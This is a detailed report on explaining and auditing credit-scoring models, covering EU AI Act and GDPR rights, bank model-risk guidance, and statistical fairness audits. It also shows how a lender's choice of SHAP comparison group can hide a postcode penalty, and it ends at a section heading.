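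The amendments also allow the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, to order companies to provide access to their systems and "explanations relating to" them. Its officials can question staff during an inspection, and it can fine companies that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These powers mainly cover systems in which one company developed both the product and the general-purpose model inside it, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Financial supervisors generally remain responsible for credit models that financial institutions provide themselves.

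### How trade secrets connect the two kinds of duty

The Austrian company had refused to disclose more because of trade secrets. Austrian law generally excluded access to personal data when access would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to withhold protected information must now give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

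As a result, an official may read the full formula while the applicant gets a short, plain-language description. The formula alone would not satisfy the applicant's right to an explanation, but the authority may need it to judge whether the secret is genuine and how much the company can reveal.

However, settling a dispute over secrecy is a narrower task than an audit. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority should also check that the company's information is accurate, but the Court of Justice mentioned only balancing the interests in its answer. For a wider investigation, a data protection authority can use its general power under the GDPR to obtain all the information it needs for its tasks. Its staff are bound by professional secrecy, which weakens a company's case for withholding material from them.

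This arrangement can also keep evidence from the people who would understand it best. A local resident who would recognise redlining in the postcode list might never see the list, and the official who does see it may know nothing about the neighbourhoods.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The 2026 amendments postponed most duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates below, except the last, which comes from the amendments.

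| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties for certain systems |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
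| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until the others are ready, a provider and an auditor may have quite different ideas of what documentation is sufficient.

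The right to explanation in Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, even though the classification of high-risk systems and the duties of documentation and logging were postponed. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, while the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to explanation in Chapter IX.

The right will probably have little effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not yet apply. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before then, unless the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. If the lender started using its model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, an applicant might have no right under Article 86. The GDPR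 and consumer credit law would still apply.

### Model-risk rules in banking

Bank supervisors had rules about models long before the AI Act. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, in a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple explicitly mentioned explainability.

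Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that the duty to explain is nevertheless implicit in many of the provisions. A bank's board must understand its models well enough to challenge them. The documentation must cover each model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits. Validators who did not build the model must judge whether it is conceptually sound. In the older US guidance, the business staff who use the model should also be able to question its assumptions when the results make no sense. These requirements would be difficult to meet with a model that nobody at the bank can explain.

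The guidelines also require more frequent and intensive checks for riskier models, and complexity is one factor that makes a model risky. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that explainability is therefore most important for the models that lack it.

Banks can respond with post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of these methods. The examples on the right apply these limitations to a lender with a more complex model.

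| Limitation | Meaning | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation does not match what the model does | An applicant pays off a debt that had little to do with the refusal |
| Instability | Small changes in the input produce very different explanations | Two almost identical applicants receive different reasons |
| Failure to generalise | The explanation does not hold for a larger population | An auditor mistakes the pattern in 50 sampled refusals for the general rule |
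| No ground truth | Nobody has a generally accepted measure of a correct or complete explanation | The bank and its supervisor disagree about whether an explanation is good enough, with no agreed way to decide |
| Misleading explanations | A plausible explanation is wrong | A supervisor accepts debt as the main reason and never asks about postcodes |

The paper therefore recommends combining several methods and setting stricter standards for models with more critical uses. A developer who prefers a complex model should have to justify that choice, for example by comparing the model's performance with that of simpler ones in various scenarios.

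The most contentious proposal is to let banks use some models that do not fully meet the standards. The model would have to perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, and its gap in explainability would have to be limited. In exchange, supervisors could require:

- frequent tests of whether the outputs are stable and repeatable, including tests by third parties
- continuous monitoring of the outputs
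- stronger data governance and human oversight
- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly when it has relevant flaws

For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests allowing them only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter minimum for the risk weights they produce.

These safeguards suit a supervisor whose main concern is the bank's solvency, but they would do less for the refused applicant. A model that deducts 10 points for the same postcodes every time would pass a repeatability test, and the applicant would still have no reasons for the refusal. Better performance does not remove the duty to explain under the GDPR, so even with a waiver from a bank supervisor, the lender would still have the same obligations to its customers.

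Supervisors may find explanations hard to follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that authorities will have to train their staff to understand what banks submit, and warn that even models people can read directly may be challenging. The problem is worse when a bank buys its model. They cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. The seller may also refuse to explain a proprietary model.

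### Different explanations for auditors and policyholders

Most existing guidelines do not adapt explanations to different readers. But in a 2025 paper on AI, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) advises insurers to tailor the level and depth of an explanation to its reader, because auditors and supervisors require more comprehensive technical information than policyholders do.

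One of its examples for consumers attributes an insurance premium mainly to driving history (40%), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). That would probably satisfy most drivers, but an auditor would want to know what makes up the other 10%, what the insurer means by location, and which average premium the shares relate to.

The IAIS also suggests that insurers could use complex models only together with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, as long as they recognise the limits of those tools. Where the risk is high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could consider a simpler model instead. They could also use the complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one. This option seems attractive for auditors, who could then directly check the model that makes the decisions.

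Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, also considers who will read the explanation. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it looked more closely at explainability where a firm had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, FINMA itself or the audit firm. FINMA examined what drives an application and how the application behaves under different conditions.

### New guidance in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom

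On 17 April 2026, the three US federal bank regulators replaced the model risk guidance that bank examiners had used since 2011, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers model development, validation, monitoring, governance and products from outside vendors. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. They plan a separate request for information about how banks use AI.

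The guidance still covers a conventional machine-learning model for credit decisions, but it would not cover a language model that reads loan applications. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Whether the lender's formula counts as a model would therefore depend on its origin. The guidance would probably cover the 10-point postcode penalty if a statistician estimated it from past defaults, but might not if a manager made it up, even though an auditor would have more reason to worry about a made-up number.

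The regulators' revised guidance on model risk management is not enforceable, and they expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, states in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to such criticism. The word "alone" may leave room for criticism when a bank has also broken a law or taken unsafe risks.

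Along with the 2011 guidance, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and its handbook on model risk, one of the few texts to address explainability directly. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook called for examiners to assess whether a bank's risk ratings took explainability into account. For models that were hard to evaluate, someone had to determine whether the level of explainability was appropriate to the model's use.

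US law requires lenders to send refused applicants a short notice, while the guidance on the much fuller information that validators and examiners need is not binding. Examiners can still demand documents under their general powers, but a bank that has never worked out why its model refuses people may have little to give them.

Canada has gone further towards explicit requirements. Guideline E-23, from its Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, covers model risk at banks and insurers. Under the 2023 draft that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, validation should ensure that the relevant stakeholders can understand a model. The office published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

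In May 2023, the United Kingdom's Prudential Regulation Authority issued principles for banks that treat a lack of explainability as one factor that makes a model complex. The regulator expects banks to communicate a model's merits and limits to its users. It defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. This would be a reasonable test for a board member, but an auditor who has to find a hidden proxy will also need a technical explanation.

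### Do these texts require explanation, or only documentation and testing?

In the EU, the argument is now mainly about how much an explanation to an affected person must contain. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A lender might prefer to read "main elements of the decision" as a short list of factors, without thresholds or weights.

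It is less clear what authorities can expect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe an overarching requirement that banks be able to explain how a model arrived at an outcome, but the only guideline they cite there is Canada's 2023 draft, which is weak support for a general rule. Their argument from the implicit duties is better, since a board can hardly challenge a model it doesn't understand. The United Arab Emirates' standards also support their view, because they allow a bank to treat a third-party model as fit for purpose only if the bank fully understands it.

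Other rules accept testing as a substitute for an explanation. For third-party models, the 2011 US guidance let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds to changes in the input, and on comparisons with other models. Japan's principles allow validators to work with the best information available. Neither requires anyone to know why the model gives a particular result.

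Under the AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, which requires some explanation. But Article 74 guarantees the authorities access only to documents, data and, if necessary, code. The express power to order explanations belongs to the AI Office. A financial supervisor could ask a bank to explain its model, and most banks would presumably try, but the Act does not specify a method or how faithful the explanation must be.

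The disagreement is partly about what "explainability" means. US agencies have defined it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, and thorough testing can show much of that. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wants the people affected to understand how a system arrived at its result, which tests alone will rarely achieve.

The texts mostly give authorities a right to documentation and tests, and leave it to companies to understand their own models. In the lender's case, post-hoc methods such as SHAP can show how much the postcode lowered a score, but not why the lender put that postcode on the list. An auditor would have to look for the reasons in the documentation of design choices, or ask the people who made those choices.

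## Checking compliance: from one decision to the whole model

An applicant who believes a refusal was a mistake usually has one explanation to work with. Two papers from 2026 both conclude that this explanation rarely proves the decision wrong.

### Why one explanation rarely overturns a refusal

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a decision by the lender's own standard. Suppose a lender wants to approve every applicant whose chance of repaying, given their data, is above 50%. Refusing an applicant with a 60% chance would then be a mistake, even if the applicant later lost their job and could not have repaid.

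In one example, researchers trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records and looked for small changes that would turn refusals into approvals. The model refused one applicant who asked for 1,344 Deutsche marks, but would have approved the same applicant for a loan 38 marks larger.

The model treats two nearly identical applications differently, so at least one of its answers is probably a mistake. A larger loan should not be easier to get, but the mistake could be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one. Most models have errors somewhere, and Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when a counterfactual conflicts with a sound rule of thumb such as "similar people should get similar decisions", there must be an error "somewhere" near the applicant. A conflict with a LIME explanation also implies a nearby error, but that error may only be in the model's estimate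 of someone's chance of repaying, while all the decisions nearby are correct.

The decision tree was a poor model. It was right 68% of the time, while rating everybody a good risk would have been right about 70% of the time. A real lender's model would probably behave less strangely, but the proof does not depend on the example.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard by requiring only enough information to trigger a review, rather than enough to overturn the decision. A single counterfactual can be enough. If a candidate would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, they can demand a review, even if a smaller change would also have got them the interview.

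The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Freiesleben and colleagues consider only whether the lender misjudged the applicant and deliberately leave out ethical objections such as discrimination.

The postcode counterfactual is harder to use than one about race. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose low results on a personality test counted against him. A counterfactual could show that better results would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that the disorder caused the low results and had little bearing on the job. The refused loan applicant would similarly have to show that the postcode list stands in for ethnicity, and nobody can show that from one person's file.

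The applicant may also not know which counterfactual to ask for. Huang and Grote point out that being white or being a man might not have helped a candidate on its own, while being both would have. With ten suspect characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

### Evidence that could justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all of them:

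- **Incorrect data.** If the lender recorded a debt of 8 but the applicant really owes 5, the correct score is 20, which is enough for approval.
- **Overruling evidence.** The applicant may have relevant information that the model doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better job.
- **Predictive multiplicity.** Other models, which the lender could just as well have chosen, would have approved the applicant.

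Incorrect data is the simplest problem to deal with. Huang and Grote argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find these errors, because the applicant would have to receive one that happens to involve the wrong figure. It is easier to show people their records and ask them to check.

Huang and Grote illustrate overruling evidence with a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as a high risk for chronic fatigue. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron, but this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to come with too much iron. The pattern is real, but the prediction is probably wrong for him. He would need a fair amount of medical knowledge to argue this, and the hospital has no model that can process his argument. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that such cases often end in negotiation.

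This evidence can't establish how the lender treats its applicants in general. Huang and Grote note that a model may perform similarly for two groups and still discriminate against an individual, or harm a group without harming every member. To check the whole model, an auditor has to start from the rule rather than from a single refusal.

### Turning the rule into a measurable claim

The claim "the lender does not discriminate" is too vague to test until an auditor chooses the groups, the outcome, the period and a tolerance. For example, the auditor could test whether the lender approved applicants from ethnic groups A and B at the same rate last year. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls equal approval rates statistical parity.

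The auditor can start by comparing approvals between groups and then investigate the reasons for any gap. The gap could come from a difference in income, so it might seem fairer to the lender to compare only applicants who would have repaid, but nobody finds out whether refused applicants would have done so.

A well-known tolerance is the US four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from hiring that treats a group's selection rate as suspicious if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, but according to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that their framework is inconsistent with federal employment law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines.

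In lending, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, a federal rule with an effective date of 21 July 2026 states that US credit law does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without intent to discriminate. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, has sued to stop the rule. The four-fifths ratio is still easy to calculate, but passing or failing it now has less legal weight in the US.

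### Drawing the sample

The sample has to contain approvals as well as refusals, and the auditor should draw it at random instead of letting the lender choose. The auditor also needs to know each applicant's ethnic group, which the lender may not record.

Sample size determines which faults an auditor is likely to see at all. Suppose a programming error affects 1 decision in 200. The chance that a random case is free of the error is 0.995, and the chance that *n* random cases are all free of it is 0.995ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one affected case, this has to be 0.05 or less:

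*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

The auditor needs 598 cases. With 50, the chance of finding the error would be 22%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises the error on sight. An auditor who misses it half the time needs 1,197 cases.

An auditor who knows which group to check needs far fewer cases. If the error affects only self-employed applicants, who make up a tenth of the total, it affects 1 in 20 of their decisions, and 59 random cases from that group are enough. A complaint from a refused applicant can therefore help an auditor decide which group to check, even when it proves little on its own. But a sample of only self-employed applicants can't be used to estimate the overall approval rate, so the auditor may need two samples.

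### Comparing the groups

Suppose the auditor samples 1,000 applicants from each group, and the lender approved 620 in group A and 550 in group B. The gap is 7 percentage points. Another sample would have given a slightly different gap, and the usual 95% interval shows by how much. With approval rates *p* and sample sizes *n*, it is:

(*p*_A − *p*_B) ± 1.96 × √( *p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n*_A + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)/*n*_B )

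For the lender, the 95% interval is 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.022, or about 2.7 to 11.3 percentage points. If many auditors drew samples like this, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap. Zero is outside the interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The ratio of the approval rates is 0.55/0.62 = 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. The interval indicates that a gap probably exists, but the rule allows gaps of this size.

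The same approval rates would mean much less in a smaller or less balanced sample:

| Applicants in A and B | 95% interval for the gap, in points | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 2.7 to 11.3 | 0.82 to 0.96 |
| 1,800 and 200 | −0.3 to 14.3 | 0.78 to 1.01 |
| 100 and 100 | −6.6 to 20.6 | 0.70 to 1.12 |

With 100 applicants per group, the data are compatible with a large gap against group B and with a smaller gap in its favour. The auditor could not tell whether the lender passes the four-fifths rule. If the true gap were 7 points, an audit of this size would detect it only about 17% of the time. A lender's report of "no significant difference" from such a small sample is therefore weak evidence that there is no gap.

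Other measures of bias have the same problem. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) examines a test of whether a model ranks people in one group more accurately than people in another. Even with 500 people per group, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was large, and that chance dropped substantially when one group was much smaller than the other.

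Ferrara and colleagues criticise fixed thresholds because the same threshold is applied to a group of 10 people and a group of 10,000. They use an interval much like the one above when there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and simulates which gaps are plausible given the few cases available.

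Auditors cannot show that a system disadvantages a group if their sample of that group is too small, whatever method they use. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before an auditor can show a disadvantage. This matters for combinations such as older women from one ethnic minority, who may be both the worst treated and the fewest in number.

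Ferrara and colleagues want to replace the fixed threshold with a test of whether the gap is zero. This creates a different problem in large samples. With a million applicants per group, a gap of 0.2 points would be statistically significant, but few regulators would want to penalise it. An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the interval and comparing it with a tolerance chosen in advance.

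### Searching for proxies

The lender's model has no input for ethnicity, so a list of each input's influence will not include it. Finding a proxy for ethnicity requires a separate test.

The auditor can check how well the postcode list predicts ethnicity. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sampled applicants in group A and 500 of the 1,000 in group B live in listed postcodes. Guessing "B" for every listed postcode and "A" for every other one would be right for 500 + 900 = 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants, or 70%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. If a model has many inputs, the auditor can train a second model to predict ethnicity from all of them, because several weak predictors may combine into a strong one.

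An input that predicts ethnicity can also help predict repayment. The lender may argue that people in listed postcodes default more often than others with the same income and debt. The auditor can check this for borrowers the lender approved, but not for applicants in listed postcodes who would have scored between 20 and 30 without the deduction. They were refused loans because of the deduction, so nobody knows how many would have repaid. Loans made before the lender introduced the list might help the auditor estimate this.

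### Testing the suspected cause

To find out how much the postcode deduction contributes to the gap, the auditor can rerun the model on the same 2,000 applicants without it:

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the deduction | 620 | 550 | 7 points |
| Without the deduction | 630 | 615 | 1.5 points |

Seventy-five people were refused only because of the deduction, 10 in group A and 65 in group B. Removing it reduces the gap by 5.5 points. Both runs use the same people, so the auditor can calculate an interval for the reduction directly from these 75 cases. The interval is fairly narrow, at about 3.9 to 7.1 points. The remaining gap of 1.5 points has an interval of about −2.7 to 5.7, so it may be due to chance.

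This is good evidence about what the model does. Only the deduction changed between the runs, so for these applicants and this threshold it caused 5.5 points of the 7-point gap. A SHAP chart could not have given the auditor this number, because SHAP divides up scores and the gap is in approvals.

The test does not show why the lender chose these postcodes, or whether people who live there are riskier borrowers. It also does not prove that the remaining gap is harmless, since discrimination elsewhere could have lowered group B's income, which the model uses.

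The test also does not predict exactly what would happen if the lender dropped the deduction. The lender would make 75 more loans in this sample and might raise the threshold of 20 to compensate. If it retrained the model without postcodes, a correlated input, such as time at an address, could partly replace them, so the auditor would have to repeat the comparison on the new model.

### Many comparisons and borderline verdicts

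Auditors usually compare more than two groups. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the lender treats everybody equally. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.25%. If the lender treated the two groups equally, a gap of 7 points or more in either direction would occur about 0.14% of the time. This is below 0.25%, so the gap would still be statistically significant after the correction.

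The correction works only if the auditor counts every comparison, including the ones that found nothing. Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors declare the groups and tests before they score anyone (*Same Model, Different People*, 2026). Otherwise an auditor could try 20 ways of dividing up the applicants and report only the most alarming result, or a lender could report only the most reassuring one.

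Zhang and Chu also found that a verdict can depend on how a computer runs the model. They audited several models on public data about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission, keeping the records, thresholds and audit code the same. Changing only the precision of the chips' arithmetic altered some individual decisions but no verdicts in the main tests. Compressing the models, which companies often do to save money, had larger effects.

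For example, a language model with 24 billion parameters had to classify people as employed or not. The full-precision version failed the audit because the gap between the sexes was 5.7 points, above the tolerance of 5. A compressed version passed with a gap of 4.2 points. Zhang and Chu do not conclude that compression made the model fairer, partly because the compressed version also selected more people, 54% instead of 45%.

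At the original thresholds, every pass-or-fail verdict that changed had a sampling interval that contained the pass mark, so those verdicts were never secure. A regulator could miss this if an auditor reported only "4.2 points, pass", without the interval and the version of the model.

### Adding up SHAP values

Global SHAP charts usually show the average size of an input's share, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. In the lender's model, the postcode's share is −7 points for an applicant with a listed postcode and +3 points for anyone else. Because 30% of applicants live in listed postcodes, the average size is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2 points.

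This number shows that the postcode matters but not who loses by it. To find out, the auditor can keep the signs and calculate the average for each group:

- Group A, 10% in listed postcodes: 0.1 × (−7) + 0.9 × 3 = +2
- Group B, 50% in listed postcodes: 0.5 × (−7) + 0.5 × 3 = −2

On average, the postcode puts group B 4 points behind group A. Whether the same SHAP values reveal this problem depends on how someone adds them up.

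These averages also have sampling error. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) explains that a global SHAP value is an average over a particular set of cases, so a different set gives a different value and might rank the inputs differently. With 100 cases, the interval around the lender's postcode average of 4.2 would be about 3.8 to 4.6.

The comparison group is another source of error. If the lender estimates the average applicant from only 50 people, the proportion living in listed postcodes could easily be anywhere from 17% to 43% instead of 30%. The postcode's share for the refused applicant would then be anywhere from −8.3 to −5.7. With 5,000 people, it would be between about −7.1 and −6.9.

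When a model has many inputs, a computer cannot try every order of adding them and has to pick some at random, which adds another source of error. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives a 95% interval for this error, the estimate ± 1.96 × σ/√*T*, where *T* is the number of random estimates and σ is their standard deviation. Halving the error takes four times as many estimates. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows how to combine this error with the error from the comparison group.

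The errors can change an auditor's conclusion. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) examines a model for house data in which local income and closeness to the ocean were the two most important inputs for one house. With 0.4% of the data, their intervals overlapped, so either could have ranked first, but with 6.4%, closeness to the ocean clearly did. For global SHAP values, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* reported in February 2026 that the most common measures still had no valid method for calculating confidence intervals, and aimed to provide one.

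When inputs are correlated, their shares depend on the choice of method, and more data does not solve this problem. Suppose the lender's file also contains each applicant's ethnic group, which the formula ignores. A version of SHAP that treats the inputs as independent gives ethnicity a share of zero, but a version that accounts for correlations gives it a nonzero share. Learning that the refused applicant belongs to group B raises the chance of a listed postcode from 30% to 50%, which lowers the expected score by 2 points. If the postcode is already known, learning the group does not change the expected score. If income and debt are unrelated to both ethnicity and postcode, averaging over all orders in which the inputs can be learned gives ethnicity a share of −1 and postcode a share of −6 instead of −7.

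Both versions are mathematically correct. The zero means that the formula does not use ethnicity, and the −1 suggests that something in the formula acts as a proxy for it. A lender could truthfully present the zero as evidence that ethnicity plays no role, so an auditor should ask which version produced a chart.

### Equally accurate models

Even a perfect explanation of a model explains only that model. Developers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that training starts from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but rely on different inputs and disagree about individuals. One model might refuse an applicant because of their postcode, while another might approve the same applicant or refuse them because of their debt.

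Freiesleben and colleagues use this disagreement to calculate a minimum chance that a decision is wrong. Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, and 30 of them would approve an applicant whom the other 70 would refuse. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 models are wrong. A lender that picked one of the 100 at random would therefore have at least a 30% chance of making the wrong decision.

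The 30% figure is less useful to the applicant than it sounds, because it is the chance of approval before the lender picked a model. If refusal is the correct answer, the 30 models that would approve the applicant are wrong. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to review the case, but I don't think the mathematics justifies automatic approval.

The alternative models may be more useful to an auditor than to the applicant. If one of them is as accurate as the lender's model and has a gap of 2 points instead of 7, the lender will find it hard to argue that it needs the postcode list. The auditor should also avoid presenting an explanation of the model as a fact about borrowers. For example, a postcode may have lowered an applicant's score even if people who live there are not bad risks.

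### What to tell a lay user

Huang and Grote suggest that experts test whether the whole model is reliable and fair, and that the public receive an assurance that the tests met an appropriate standard. Lay users do not need the Bonferroni correction or the average SHAP values. Even the data protection experts whom State and colleagues interviewed struggled with SHAP charts.

Most of the main findings can still go into plain language, preferably as counts of people:

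| Finding | A possible wording |
|---|---|
| The applicant's own result | "Without the postcode deduction, you would have scored 24 and got the loan." |
| The gap | "Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender approved 620 in group A and 550 in group B." |
| The uncertainty | "We checked a sample. Among all applicants, the gap is probably between 27 and 113 per 1,000." |
| The cause | "Without the deduction, the lender would have approved 630 and 615." |
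| A search that found no errors | "We found no errors in 598 random decisions, but there could still be some, probably in fewer than 1 in 200." |
| Disagreement between models | "Other models that are just as accurate would have approved you, so you may want to ask for a review." |

Nobody has tested these wordings on applicants. Group figures are also easy to misapply to one person. The lender refused 450 group B applicants in the sample, and it would have refused 385 of them even without the deduction. A person in group B who reads only about the gap may wrongly conclude that it explains their own refusal, so the group figures should come with the individual result.

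Applicants could also check their own suspicions. Freiesleben and colleagues want to let them try a limited set of alternative inputs on the model. Huang and Grote propose something similar and add case workers, who would know which questions are worth asking, though they admit this would cost money.

They also want to limit the number of queries, because outsiders could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. The limit would have to be very low for a formula as simple as the lender's. An applicant who already knows their score could work out all three weights with only three more queries, one with a different income, one with a different debt and one with an unlisted postcode.

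## Checking an explanation supplied by the party under audit

An auditor who can rerun the lender's model on 2,000 applicants can measure the effect of the postcode list without an explanation from the lender. But many audits begin with explanations that the lender wrote, and the lender would probably prefer them to focus on debt rather than postcodes.

### Explanations between people with opposed interests

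*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial contexts. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative context because they all want the explanation to be as informative as possible. A bank and an applicant it has refused are in an adversarial one. The bank expects the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to give one that nobody can contest.

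The bank doesn't have to lie. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, only many reasonable ways to summarise how the inputs relate to the output. The bank can choose among them by choosing:

- the explanation method
- the settings of that method
- the model itself, since several models may be about equally accurate
- the reference data, meaning the people with whom the method compares the applicant

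Bordt and colleagues tested these choices with standard software on public data. They used four methods to explain one model's prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked capital gains first. On a set of German credit records, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals from one model still worked on another type of model.

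In another test, two models agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes patients, but their SHAP charts differed even for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. On breast cancer data, the SHAP charts of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same type of model trained on random labels, which was right only 36% of the time.

Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods disagree because they measure different things, but they object to the bank deciding which of those things to measure.

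### The lender picks a comparison group

The refused applicant, with an income of 40, a debt of 8 and a listed postcode, scored 14. Compared with all applicants, whose average score is 27, the postcode was the main reason for the low score. The lender could instead compare the applicant only with people from listed postcodes. Suppose these people have an average income of 38 and an average debt of 6. Their average score is 38 − 12 − 10 = 16, and the SHAP shares change:

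| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants from listed postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | +2 |
| Debt | −4 | −4 |
| Listed postcode | −7 | 0 |
| Sum | −13 | −2 |

Both columns are correct. In the second, the postcode has no share because everyone in the comparison group also has a listed postcode. Income now counts in the applicant's favour, and debt is the only input that counts against them. The lender could defend this comparison group as fairer because it compares applicants with people who live in similar places.

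Collecting more explanations of this kind would not help the auditor. If the lender compares every applicant with people from the same type of postcode, the postcode's share is zero for everybody, and it would come last in a global SHAP chart. The missing points end up in the starting averages, which are 16 for listed postcodes and about 31.7 for the others. An auditor who asks for these averages would notice the gap, but could not see it in a chart that shows only the shares.

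Bordt and colleagues show the same effect with two artificial groups of people. Changing the reference data moved almost all the credit from one input to the other, even though the model and the person stayed the same.

### Testing the decisions instead

To check whether an explanation is related to the model at all, an examiner must be able to submit test cases and see the decisions. Bordt and colleagues point out that such an examiner could test for discrimination directly. They conclude that the explanations are then useless and advise the examiner to ignore them. With the source code and training data, the examiner could confirm that the lender had implemented SHAP properly, but not that SHAP with this comparison group gives the correct explanation, because there is no single correct explanation.

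In the lender's case, a direct test can take just two applications. The auditor submits the refused applicant's details with a listed postcode and then with an unlisted one, and only the second application succeeds.

Not every applicant would reveal the deduction this way, since some would get the same decision with either postcode. In the earlier sample of 2,000 people, 600 lived in listed postcodes, and 75 of them, or one in eight, were refused a loan because of the deduction. An auditor who switches the postcodes of 23 random applicants from listed areas therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one whose decision changes.

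Bordt and colleagues also consider when a provider has a reason to be truthful. If people can check explanations and will deal with the provider again, the provider loses their trust by giving a false one. A refused applicant usually receives one letter and has no way to check it. A supervisor may deal with the same bank for decades, which should make the bank more careful about what it says, but only if the supervisor has some chance of catching a misleading explanation.

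### Misleading explanations are hard to detect

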